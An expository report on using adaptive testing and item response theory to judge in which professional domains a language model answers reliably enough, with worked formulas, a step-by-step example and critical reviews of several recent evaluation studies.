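# Adaptive testing for mapping where a language model's knowledge can be trusted, domain by domain

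## How adaptive tests work and what a knowledge boundary could mean

In an adaptive test, the answers so far determine the next question. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, and the test ends once the score is precise enough for its purpose. Psychologists and examination boards developed the method for people, and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, uses it. The method is based on item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics (the science of measuring mental traits) in which a hidden quantity, ability, explains which questions a person gets right. Researchers have since applied both the method and the theory to AI systems, mostly to save money. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full run of one language model through HELM, a large collection of tests, took over 4,000 hours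 of GPU time or about $10,000 in fees.

Asking fewer questions matters most when a model must be tested in many domains. Suppose a company wants to use one model in forty domains, such as pharmacology, contract law and tax accounting, and will let it answer unsupervised only where it is right at least 95 percent of the time. At a thousand questions per domain, the company would have to collect and grade forty thousand answers, then do it again for the next model. An adaptive test might separate the trustworthy domains from the rest with far fewer questions. But "knowledge boundary" has at least three meanings, and a test that finds one kind of boundary may not find the others.

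### Three meanings of "knowledge boundary"

The company wants to know in which domains the model answers at least 95 percent of questions correctly, its threshold for reliability. The boundary then separates domains that pass from domains that fail, and this report calls each result a domain verdict. The verdict depends on which questions belong to the domain and in what proportions, since a model may correctly answer 98 percent of questions on common drugs but 70 percent of those on rare interactions. It also depends on whether the questions are sound. GPT-4o scored 85.7 percent on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and Zhuang and colleagues ask whether the 14.3 percent it got wrong reflects the model's limits, momentary lapses or bad questions. Even a model that passes with 95 percent gets one answer in twenty wrong, and the verdict doesn't identify which ones.

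A boundary can also fall within a domain, at the level of difficulty where the model stops being reliable. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, plot an AI system's success rate against problem difficulty. The curve should start high and fall as difficulty rises. Their example is a pocket calculator, which multiplies anything up to its digit capacity and fails beyond it, so a single number describes where to stop trusting it. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would also have a boundary, but no level of difficulty would describe it. A difficulty limit therefore exists only if failures increase with difficulty, which needs to be checked for each model and domain.

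The finest-grained meaning of a knowledge boundary places each question inside or outside what the model knows. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines this formally, treating a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs that express the same fact. "Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit?" and "Aspirin works by blocking what?" would belong to the same set. If the model gives the right answer with probability above some threshold ε for every wording tried, it knows the fact whatever the prompt. If only some wordings succeed, the knowledge is there but sensitive to the prompt. If every possible wording fails, the model lacks the fact. A last category covers what no human knows either. Even for one fact, then, the boundary depends on the value of ε and the wordings tried. Wang and Lu (2026) use the same question-by-question meaning in *Knowledge Boundary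 Discovery for Large Language Models*. They use reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to build an agent that generates questions a given model can answer confidently and questions it cannot. Together, the two sets of questions mark the boundary.

Adaptive tests measure ability on a scale of difficulty, so they most directly find a model's difficulty limit. Judging whether the model can be trusted in a domain takes a further calculation. For a single question, the tests give only a probability that the model will answer correctly.

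### Response models with one to four parameters

All three readings of a test result go through a response model, the formula that gives the probability of a correct answer. It relates the test-taker's ability, written θ, to the properties of an item, meaning one test question together with its scoring rule. The simplest version has one parameter per item, the difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

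The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places a test-taker's ability (θ) and an item's difficulty (b) on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. It is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 95 percent when it is three units higher.

Items differ in how sharply they separate the able from the less able, so the two-parameter model adds discrimination, a:

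P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A high value of a makes the curve steep, so the chance of success goes from low to high over a narrow range of ability. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88 percent of the time when a = 2, but only 62 percent of the time when a = 0.5.

On multiple-choice items even a hopeless test-taker sometimes succeeds. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c, usually called the guessing parameter:

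P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

If a question has four equally tempting options, the guessing parameter c is 0.25, and the chance of a correct answer at θ = b rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. c can be higher than the rate of random guessing. Zhuang and colleagues show a MedQA question that describes such a typical case of anorexia nervosa that common sense is nearly enough to answer it.

The four-parameter model replaces (1 − c) with (d − c), where d, the upper asymptote, is a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer. The ceiling may be below 1 because able people slip and answer keys contain mistakes. Tests for humans rarely include d, but it matters a good deal for a reliability threshold, because even the ablest test-taker cannot be expected to get 95 percent correct on items with d = 0.9.

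The parameters come from item calibration, which fits the formula to the answers of many earlier test-takers. Neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known at the outset, so a common procedure, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe, starts with rough guesses at the abilities, uses them to estimate the item parameters, re-estimates the abilities from those parameters, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. The resulting scale is relative, so an ability of 1.6 usually means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the calibrating models. It does not by itself show that a model is right 95 percent of the time.

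### Why items near 50 percent are the most informative

To choose the next item, the test needs a measure of how much each unused item would narrow the estimate of ability. The usual one is Fisher information. For an item scored right or wrong it equals the squared slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the answer:

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / [P(1 − P)]

In the two-parameter model the slope works out as aP(1 − P). Squaring it and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves

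I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Since P(1 − P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², the information is greatest when P is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. It is 0.25a² at that point and falls to 0.16a² at 80 percent success, 0.0475a² at 95 percent, and about 0.01a² at 99 percent. If a model is almost sure to get an item right, a right answer barely changes the estimate of its ability, and a wrong answer, which would change the estimate more, is rare.

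An item's peak information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, a, so doubling a quadruples the peak and narrows it. A right answer is weaker evidence when the test-taker could have guessed it. With a guessing rate of c = 0.25, the peak falls from 0.25a² to roughly 0.155a² and moves to items the test-taker gets right about 68 percent of the time.

### The adaptive loop, with three steps worked through

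Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describes the standard procedure. The test draws on an item bank, a set of items that have already been calibrated. The first item can be chosen using prior information about the test-taker (for a language model, perhaps its predecessor's score) or at random within a limited range of difficulty. A poor first choice has little effect because the test recovers within a few items.

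After each answer, the computer re-estimates ability (θ), normally by maximum likelihood, which finds the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If the answers so far are all right or all wrong, no finite value does this, so at the start the test typically assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution and combines that assumption with the answers. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a starting distribution throughout. To choose the next item, the computer takes the unused one with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.

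Suppose a pharmacology bank has six items under the two-parameter model. The tester knows nothing about the language model, so the estimate of its ability starts at 0 with a standard error of 1.

| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Information at θ = 0 | at θ = 0.49 | at θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.56 | used | used |
| C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
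| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.49 | used |
| F | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Item B has the most information at θ = 0, so the test asks it first. The model answers correctly. The most probable ability, given that answer and the starting assumption, rises to 0.49, and the standard error falls to 0.82.

Item D is closest in difficulty to the current ability estimate of 0.49, but because of its low discrimination it provides only a third as much information as E, so the test picks E. The model answers incorrectly. The estimate drops to 0.25 and the standard error to 0.71.

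Now C is the best remaining item, and the model answers it correctly. The estimate rises to 0.53, with a standard error of 0.65. Item F is the most discriminating in the bank, but it is never close to being selected because it is far too hard for this model.

When to stop depends on what the test is for. A test meant to give a precise score runs until the standard error, which is 1 divided by the square root of the summed information, falls below a set value. Weiss gives 0.25 as an example, which requires a total information of 16. The three answers above and the starting assumption together provide 2.34, and even perfectly matched items with a = 1.5 add only 0.56 each, so this test needs at least 25 more. A pass-or-fail test can stop as soon as a band of two standard errors around the estimate is entirely on one side of the pass mark, so it is usually shorter when the test-taker's ability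 is further from that mark.

Stopping early is risky, as a sample record printed by Weiss shows. After five items, the examinee's estimate was 2.38 with a standard error of 0.61, giving a band from 1.16 to 3.60. If the pass mark had been 1.0, the examinee would have passed at that point. Three wrong answers later, the estimate was 0.36. It was back up to 1.52 by item 20 and was 1.55 at item 40, with a band from 1.11 to 1.99, so the early pass would have been correct, though partly by luck. Such tests set a minimum length for this reason. *Computer-Adaptive Testing* (Linacre, 2000) adds a requirement that matters for broad domains: the test should not stop before it has covered every topic, however certain the total score already is.

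The share of right answers in an adaptive test is nearly useless as a measure of reliability, because the test selects items the language model gets right about half the time. The tester has to calculate reliability from the response model instead. In the example, the language model got two of three items right, but its ability of 0.53 implies an average success rate of about 50 percent over the six items in the bank. To judge a domain, the tester has to average over items that represent what users will ask. To set a difficulty limit, the tester solves for the difficulty at which P equals 0.95. With a = 1.5, that point is 1.96 units below the model's ability, at −1.43, which is easier than anything in the bank. Zhuang and colleagues say the "ability boundary" of a system that passes an item of difficulty 0.6 and fails one of difficulty 0.8 probably lies between the two. The system has even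 odds of success at that boundary, so the difficulty at which one could trust it is well below. The test collects most of its evidence around 50 percent and relies on the shape of the curve to estimate where success reaches 95 percent, so a badly fitting curve causes the most error at the success rates the company needs to know about.

### What the method assumes

Item response theory assumes monotonicity, unidimensionality, local independence and invariance, according to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*. Each assumption can fail in ordinary school tests, and more easily in tests of language models.

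Unidimensionality means that one ability accounts for performance on all the items of a test. Linacre gives the example of a mathematics problem written in difficult prose. A child who gets it wrong may be weak at arithmetic or weak at reading, and there is no way to tell which from the score. An adaptive test makes this worse, because it lowers its single ability estimate and moves on to easier arithmetic even when the child's difficulty was with the vocabulary. As a partial remedy, Linacre suggests occasionally giving an item well above or below the estimated level to find gaps in what someone knows.

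Local independence means that once ability is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. A history quiz violates this if one question asks what year the Second World War ended and a later one mentions "the peace of 1945". Five questions on one reading passage also violate it, because someone who misreads the passage may get all five wrong. The formulas treat such answers as separate evidence, so the standard error comes out too small.

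Monotonicity means that more ability never lowers the chance of answering an item correctly. A primary-school item that asks whether one can take five from three, with "no" as the keyed answer, violates this because seven-year-olds do well on it while older children who have learned about negative numbers get it wrong. Calibration gives such an item negative discrimination. Zhuang and colleagues report that the item with the most negative discrimination in one inspected sample from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, had a faulty annotation. Testers can find and delete such items. Balkır and colleagues remove every item on which weaker models outscore stronger ones.

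The remaining assumption is that an item's parameters, its difficulty and discrimination, stay the same from one group of test-takers to the next and from one year to the next. Linacre's sample bank, published in 2000, contains a counterexample. One item, rated slightly harder than average, asks for the capital of West Germany and offers both Bonn (the keyed answer) and Berlin. The answer was a current fact for a pupil in 1985, but it is history for one born after reunification, who may be tempted by Berlin, so the old difficulty rating no longer holds. This kind of change is called parameter drift. A related problem, differential item functioning, occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common source of unfairness in human tests. Because of this problem, difficulty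 ratings taken from people may not apply to language models, some of which have wrongly answered whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger. The test-takers used for calibration should therefore be models too. Even then, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress, the parameters depend on which systems were used and may change with them.

### From Binet to language models

Adaptive testing is older than item response theory, the mathematics now used for it. Weiss traces it to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, in which a psychologist started a child at a plausible age level, worked down until the child got every item at a level right, then worked up until the child got every item wrong. In Weiss's illustration, the child answers 60 of the 210 available items. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, laid much of the groundwork for item response theory in 1952 and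 later explored how to use it to select items. From the 1970s, computers made it practical to adapt a test after every answer. David Weiss and G. Gage Kingsbury's *Application of Computerized Adaptive Testing to Educational Problems* (1984) became a standard reference for the parts of such a test: a calibrated item bank, a starting point, a selection rule, a scoring method and a stopping rule.

A 1993 nursing test that Linacre describes addressed a problem similar to the company's. It measured students separately in calculations, principles of drug administration and effects of medications, with an item bank for each. The item difficulties came from paper tests taken by 4,496 people. Each adaptive test stopped after at most 30 items, with a standard error of about 0.4. That is much less precise than the result in Weiss's example.

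Researchers gave programs parts of intelligence tests as early as 1964, according to Ye and colleagues. They began calibrating test items on machines around 2015 and 2016, when Prudêncio, Martínez-Plumed and others treated machine-learning classifiers as the test-takers, and Lalor and colleagues built a scale for language-processing systems. At first, researchers mainly used these methods to find benchmark items that were too easy, uninformative or wrong. Later they used them to select small subsets of items, and in 2025 Hofmann and colleagues published a fully adaptive test for language models.

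*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 119 papers on making language-model evaluation more efficient, through adaptive testing or other methods, with rapid growth since 2024. It defines the goal of this work as approximating the score or ranking that a full benchmark run would have given. Deciding pass or fail in each of forty domains is a different goal, closer to that of the nursing test than to that of a leaderboard, because a method can rank models well without showing whether any of them is right 95 percent of the time.

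## The case for adaptive tests of a latent ability

Benchmark questions differ widely in how much they reveal about a given language model. A tester who knows each question's difficulty and discrimination can skip those that would reveal little. Researchers who favour adaptive tests therefore argue that a few dozen well-chosen questions can place a model on the ability scale about as well as thousands of arbitrary ones.

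The same researchers also think the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3 percent on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The model that did better on the hard questions had an estimated ability of 1.2, and the one that did better on the easy questions had an estimated ability of 0.6. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that cannot share test questions because of privacy rules. If each hospital tests a different model on its own questions, a difference in average scores could come from the models or from the difficulty of the questions. Ability estimates correct for difficulty, so the hospitals could compare their results if someone has put all the questions on one scale.

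Adaptive testing would let the company with forty domains ask about 1,480 questions instead of 40,000, if each domain needed about 37 questions, as in the medical study below.

### A medical examination in 37 questions

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, gave 38 models questions from a Chinese national examination for medical students. The examination centre keeps its bank of 2,815 multiple-choice items secret, so the items are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. However, the study sent the whole bank to several companies' servers, which makes the secrecy less certain for future models. Zheng and colleagues took the item parameters from a two-parameter model fitted to the answers of more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year students. An ability of 0 is therefore that of the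 average student.

Every model took the test twice, once with all 2,815 items and once adaptively. The adaptive version began with a random item and then selected items by Fisher information. It used a standard normal prior and stopped when the standard error fell to 0.316. On this scale, reliability equals 1 minus the squared standard error, so 0.316 corresponds to a reliability of 0.90, a common target in human testing.

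The adaptive tests averaged 37 items, or 1.3 percent of the bank. Their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with the full-bank estimates, and the two rankings of the 38 models were identical. Average testing time fell from 6.85 hours to 8.4 minutes per model. The paper's abstract also says the cost per model falls from about $1,475 to under $5, but that is a projection for a different benchmark with 59,254 items.

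Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the ability score reflects anything beyond skill at multiple choice. They gave 34 of the models 141 open-ended medical questions and had two other language models grade the answers. The grades from each grader had a correlation of 0.83 with the adaptive ability score. This is good evidence that the score broadly measures medical knowledge, but weaker evidence about differences between strong models. The sample ranges from a model with half a billion parameters to the best commercial systems of 2025, and almost any two knowledge tests would rank models similarly across most of that range.

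### Where the saving comes from

Thirty-seven items may sound surprisingly few, but it is about what the theory predicts. The standard normal prior counts as 1 unit of information, since it has a variance of 1. An item with discrimination a = 1 that the model has even odds of answering correctly adds 0.25. After n such items the standard error is

SE = 1 / √(1 + 0.25n)

Setting this equal to 0.316 gives 1 + 0.25n = 10, so n = 36. The average discrimination in the medical bank is 1.01. The shortest tests needed 23 items, which fits a selection rule that favors more discriminating items, because 23 well-matched items are enough when a = 1.25.

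This calculation does not depend on the size of the bank, so a test drawn from 100,000 items would also stop after about 36. A saving of "98.7 percent" therefore mostly reflects how many items the bank contained. It also reflects a choice to accept a much less precise score than the full bank gives. Isolating the effect of adaptive selection requires comparing it with random selection at the same precision.

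Zheng and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation. They generated 3,600 artificial test-takers with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5 and used the response model to simulate their answers. To reach a standard error of 0.316, adaptive selection needed 58 items on average and random selection needed 89. The simulated tests were longer than the real ones because many of the artificial test-takers were far better or worse than the bank was designed for. Accepting the larger standard error therefore shortens the test from 2,815 items to 89, and adaptive selection cuts the remainder by about a third. With tests fixed at 50 items, the typical error was 0.40 for adaptive selection and 0.51 for random selection.

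The gain of a third is modest because most items in the bank are nearly interchangeable. Item difficulties in the bank have a standard deviation of only 0.20, and discriminations only 0.08. Adaptive selection helps more where items differ more, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found for the discrimination of items in six safety benchmarks.

### Too few hard questions for the best models

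The hardest item in the medical bank has a difficulty of 1.44, and few others come close. The best models have abilities above 2. An adaptive test of such a model soon runs out of items near the model's level and has to use easier ones, so it takes longer to reach the same precision.

| Model | Ability, full bank | Percent correct, full bank | Items in adaptive test | Ability, adaptive | Percent correct, adaptive |
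|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.25 | 90.7 | 73 | 2.42 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.17 | 90.1 | 70 | 2.34 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 | 85.5 | 52 | 1.70 | 86.5 |
| o1-mini | 1.53 | 82.6 | 42 | 1.43 | 88.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.50 | 82.2 | 41 | 1.43 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.25 | 56.7 | 23 | 0.36 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 53.0 | 23 | −0.10 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.18 | 46.1 | 24 | −0.24 | 62.5 |
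| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.79 | 31.6 | 29 | −0.86 | 34.5 |

OpenAI's o1, the top model, got 90.4 percent of its 73 adaptive items right, almost exactly its score on the whole item bank. On a properly targeted test, it would have got around 50 percent right. The adaptive test was therefore little different for o1 from an ordinary sample of 73 questions. Stronger models have appeared since, and they would need even longer tests.

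Because the items are so alike, abilities in this bank are easy to convert back into percentages. An average item has a = 1.01 and b close to 0, so a model with ability θ should get a share 1 / (1 + e^−1.01θ) right. At 2.25 this gives 90.7 percent, which is o1's actual score. A score of 95 percent would require an ability of about 2.9, which none of the 38 models reached. A band of two standard errors around an ability of 2.25 runs from about 1.62 to 2.88, or from 84 to 95 percent correct. That is precise enough to separate o1 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model is right 88 or 94 percent of the time would learn very little from it.

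Zheng and colleagues don't offer the test as a safety clearance, partly because a model may answer complex questions correctly and still lack basic safety-critical knowledge. They suggest that future adaptive tests include compulsory basic safety questions and end if the model fails them.

### Is a perfect ranking plausible?

A rank correlation of exactly 1.0 means that all 38 models have the same rank on the full bank and the adaptive test. With standard errors of about 0.3, this is very hard to believe. Six of the models have full-bank abilities between 0.93 and 0.99. These differences are much smaller than the standard errors, so the adaptive test should order the six almost at random, and only one of the 720 possible orders matches the full bank. Another six models lie between 0.70 and 0.81, where the odds of a match are not much better. The chance of getting both groups right is well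 below one in ten thousand, even before counting the other 26 models.

The errors are also oddly small. The adaptive estimates differ from the full-bank estimates by 0.15 (root mean square), about half of what the stopping rule implies. Given the spread of the 38 abilities, standard errors of 0.316 should produce a correlation of about 0.92 with the full bank, but the study found 0.988. The simulation also gave 0.988, but that is expected because its test-takers were spread over a much wider range, which raises the correlation.

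Some individual results don't fit the response model either. Qwen2.5-3B got 15 of 24 adaptive items right and received an ability estimate of −0.24, while Qwen2.5-7B got 10 of 23 right and received −0.10. This could happen if the smaller model had much easier items, but the bank contains few items that easy, and the selection rule should have moved on to harder ones. o1-mini and Kimi K2 received the same estimate, 1.43, for 88 and 76 percent correct on tests of almost equal length. The prior should have pulled the strongest models' estimates down by about a tenth, yet the top eight all received higher estimates from the adaptive test than from the full bank.

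One possible explanation is that someone mistakenly sorted the two columns of abilities separately, from highest to lowest. That would make the rank correlation 1.0 whatever the data were, and the abilities would no longer match the percentages beside them. This is a guess that the published figures can neither confirm nor rule out. It is safer to expect a correlation of a little over 0.9 between an adaptive test of this kind and the full bank. That would still be a good result for 37 questions, but models with similar abilities would often swap ranks.

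### Fluid Benchmarking and what each ingredient adds

The medical study relied on the answers of 40,000 students. Most adaptive tests for language models use the answers of other models, which public leaderboards provide in large numbers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to fit a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks. It then applied the adaptive test to 61 to 94 snapshots from the training run of each of six other models. Training runs suit the method well because the same model goes from near-random guessing to competence, and developers want to check on it often. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the most informative items are very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end.

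The experiment is especially useful because it separates two features of adaptive tests, scoring by ability instead of percent correct and choosing the items adaptively. Hofmann and colleagues compared percent correct on a random sample, an ability score on a random sample, and the full adaptive test. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much the score fluctuated from one snapshot to the next. Lower is better for both.

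| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random, percent correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness | Random, percent correct | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Adaptive, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

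With 100 items, scoring by ability reduces the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6, and adaptive selection reduces it by only another 1.9. Most of the improvement in jumpiness, however, comes from adaptive selection. Testers could therefore get much of the benefit for comparing models by scoring a random sample of items with a response model, but they have more reason to select items adaptively if they want to follow one model over time.

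Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and other researchers have checked many of its questions for labelling errors. Random tests of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive tests. Faulty items tend to have low discrimination, so the selection rule passes over them. This helps with a reliability threshold of 95 percent, where a few wrong answer keys can determine whether a model passes. However, the rule does not distinguish faulty items from sound ones that strong and weak models alike get wrong, so it also avoids those sound items, which a company would very much want to know about.

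The right test length also varies. When Hofmann and colleagues ended each test once the standard error was low enough, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

### ATLAS and a larger pool of models

Li and colleagues built a similar system called ATLAS for finished models. They calibrated five benchmarks on answers from more than 3,000 language models, using the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing. At each step, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items so that the same few don't appear in every test. A test stops when the standard error reaches a target, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

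The table gives average errors, measured against the full bank, for the strictest target (a standard error of 0.1). For comparison, it includes a random sample of 100 items scored with the same response model.

| Benchmark | ATLAS items | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random | Error in percentage points, ATLAS | Error in percentage points, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
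| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

On HellaSwag, 41 adaptive items out of 5,600 estimated ability better than 100 random ones. But the advantage shrinks when the ability estimate is converted back into percent correct, the measure used for a reliability threshold. By that measure, the adaptive tests roughly equal the random ones with 41 to 70 percent as many items, and on TruthfulQA they do slightly worse. An average error of 2 to 5 percentage points is also large when the threshold is 95 percent.

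The reported standard errors look too small on two of the three benchmarks. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average absolute error should be 0.08. It is smaller on TruthfulQA, at 0.064, but about twice as large on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Perhaps the items in those two benchmarks are not as independent as the formula assumes, or the curves fit less well where ATLAS uses them most. A pass-or-fail test that relied on those standard errors would stop too early.

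Before an ATLAS test begins, Li and colleagues also remove every item that was answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time, because such items hardly distinguish between models. This makes sense for ranking, but it removes the questions on which a failure would be most alarming to someone deciding which model to trust. The percentage that ATLAS reconstructs covers only the remaining items.

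The paper's best evidence for a latent ability comes from comparing related tests. Model rankings on MMLU's college chemistry and high-school chemistry questions had a correlation of only 0.44 when based on raw score, but 0.90 when based on estimated ability. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.74. If estimated ability were just the score in a more complicated form, it should not carry over between tests so much better than the score does. Li and colleagues also stress that 23 to 31 percent of models move more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but ten places is a small change in a list of 3,000.

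ATLAS estimated ability fairly accurately for unfamiliar models. Li and colleagues left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration for ARC, a set of science questions, and then tested them. The average error in estimated ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. It rose to 0.126 for models released after those used in calibration.

### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

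All these systems need many models to answer each question before anyone can use it, which is expensive for a company that wants to add its own questions. Truong and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting difficulty from the wording. A language model turns each question, together with a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning, and a linear formula converts those numbers into a difficulty. They call this amortized calibration, because the work of fitting the formula is spread over every later question. Across 22 datasets and 172 models, the predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

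They use the Rasch model, in which difficulty is the only item parameter. The two- and three-parameter models did no better, probably because 172 models are too few to estimate the extra parameters. Under the Rasch model, every item has the same peak information, so the adaptive test only has to match difficulty to ability. In simulations with 200 artificial test-takers, the adaptive test reached a reliability of 0.95 with an average of 53 percent fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86 percent fewer.

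Truong and colleagues report that 31 questions were enough on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the Rasch model. A Rasch item adds at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 perfectly matched items add 7.75. For abilities with a standard deviation of 1, that gives a reliability of about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 should take around 76 questions. The comparison with random selection may still be sound, but the figure of 31 is not a safe guide to how long a test needs to be.

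A second comparison is also less impressive than it looks. Truong and colleagues scored models on 50 questions and used the results to predict which of another 50 they would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from ability and difficulty together scored 0.78, and predictions from the plain average scored 0.5. But an average gives the same prediction for every question, so it can't identify which ones a model will miss. The result shows that knowing a question's difficulty is useful, but not that the average was a bad estimate of how many questions the model would get right.

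If the adaptive test calls for a difficulty that no item in the bank has, a second model writes a new question. Truong and colleagues trained this model with a reward for hitting a target difficulty. The reward used predicted difficulty, so the model learned to satisfy the formula, and its questions may not be as hard for other models as predicted. In their one outside check, they generated two sets of 1,000 AIR-Bench questions and gave them to 35 models. For the eight models kept out of the calibration, abilities measured on generated and original questions correlated at 0.81, which is encouraging, though eight models is a very small sample.

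This version of adaptive testing is the easiest for other people to use, because Truong and colleagues have built it into HELM, the collection of tests mentioned earlier, with ready-made question difficulties for 22 datasets. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, which was not among the calibrating models, using Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, the adaptive estimate was closer to the full-dataset ability than the estimate from random questions. They note that when all models answer the same questions, Rasch ability and average score produce the same ranking, so the method helps only when models answer different questions.

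### Graded answers and the length of reasoning

So far every answer has been right or wrong, but summaries and translations usually get a score between 0 and 1. Balkır and colleagues adapt the method to such scores. The same S-shaped curve now gives the expected score, μ, and the actual score has variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. Scores therefore vary most when the expected score is one half, as with right-or-wrong items, and the rule for selecting items hardly changes.

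Balkır and colleagues ranked held-out models on five tasks using 2 percent of the items. Agreement with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation), was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items and 0.71 for a fixed set of the most discriminating items. Calibration requires additional work, which the savings offset after about 70 models. The method left 51 percent of pairs undecided, compared with 26 percent for the full data, and was right about 99 percent of the pairs it ordered. The study aims only to recover the ranking and makes no claim about the underlying ability.

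In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use the length of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers as evidence of its ability. They gave 138 models problems from four mathematics benchmarks and found that more able models tend to write more, so length can help to estimate ability. If ρ is the correlation between ability and speed (the tendency to write briefly), the prior's contribution to the information rises from 1 to 1 / (1 − ρ²). With ρ = −0.8, the value in their simulation, it rises to 2.78, a gain of about as much information as seven well-matched items with a = 1 provide. In one test on 100 competition problems, using length reduced the average error in predicting answers to unseen questions from 0.269 to 0.183.

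This is a drawback when deciding whether to trust a model. On AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems, one Qwen model answered 15 correctly and another answered 14 with longer reasoning, and the new method ranked the second one higher. Longer reasoning may well be a sign of ability across a population of models, but the company will rely on one particular model and has no reason to accept wrong answers because they come with more reasoning.

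### Scores for benchmarks, not for domains

None of these systems reports a separate result for each professional domain. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS come closest, since they estimate one ability per benchmark, and a benchmark like GSM8K covers a fairly narrow skill. Hofmann and colleagues also tried estimating a single ability for all six benchmarks, which worked worse than estimating one for each. But their system still estimates only one ability for MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. HELM's difficulties are available for each dataset, but the main analysis by Truong and colleagues estimates a single ability per model across all 22 datasets. Balkır and colleagues rank models separately for each task and scoring method, and Xu and colleagues estimate abilities for each mathematics benchmark.

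The medical test gives one score for all of medicine. Its selection rule ignores specialty, so two models may get different mixtures of cardiology and neurology, and a model may pass without answering any questions on some subjects. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, sorted 2,809 questions from the same examination centre into 22 specialties, with 454 questions in endocrinology and 304 in cardiology but only 6 in pharmacology and 3 in radiology. A random test of 37 of these questions would include one on pharmacology about once in 13 tries. An adaptive test for pharmacology alone would run out of questions long before its standard error fell to 0.316.

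The companion study reports results by specialty, but it is not adaptive. It gave every question to 41 models and used cognitive diagnosis, which compares a model's pattern of answers with the patterns expected from someone who has or hasn't mastered each specialty. The results are hard to use. All 41 models counted as having mastered cardiology and 14 other specialties, and none had mastered liver disorders. The 41 included Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got only 32 percent right on the question bank in the adaptive study, so "mastery" here is clearly far below 95 percent reliability.

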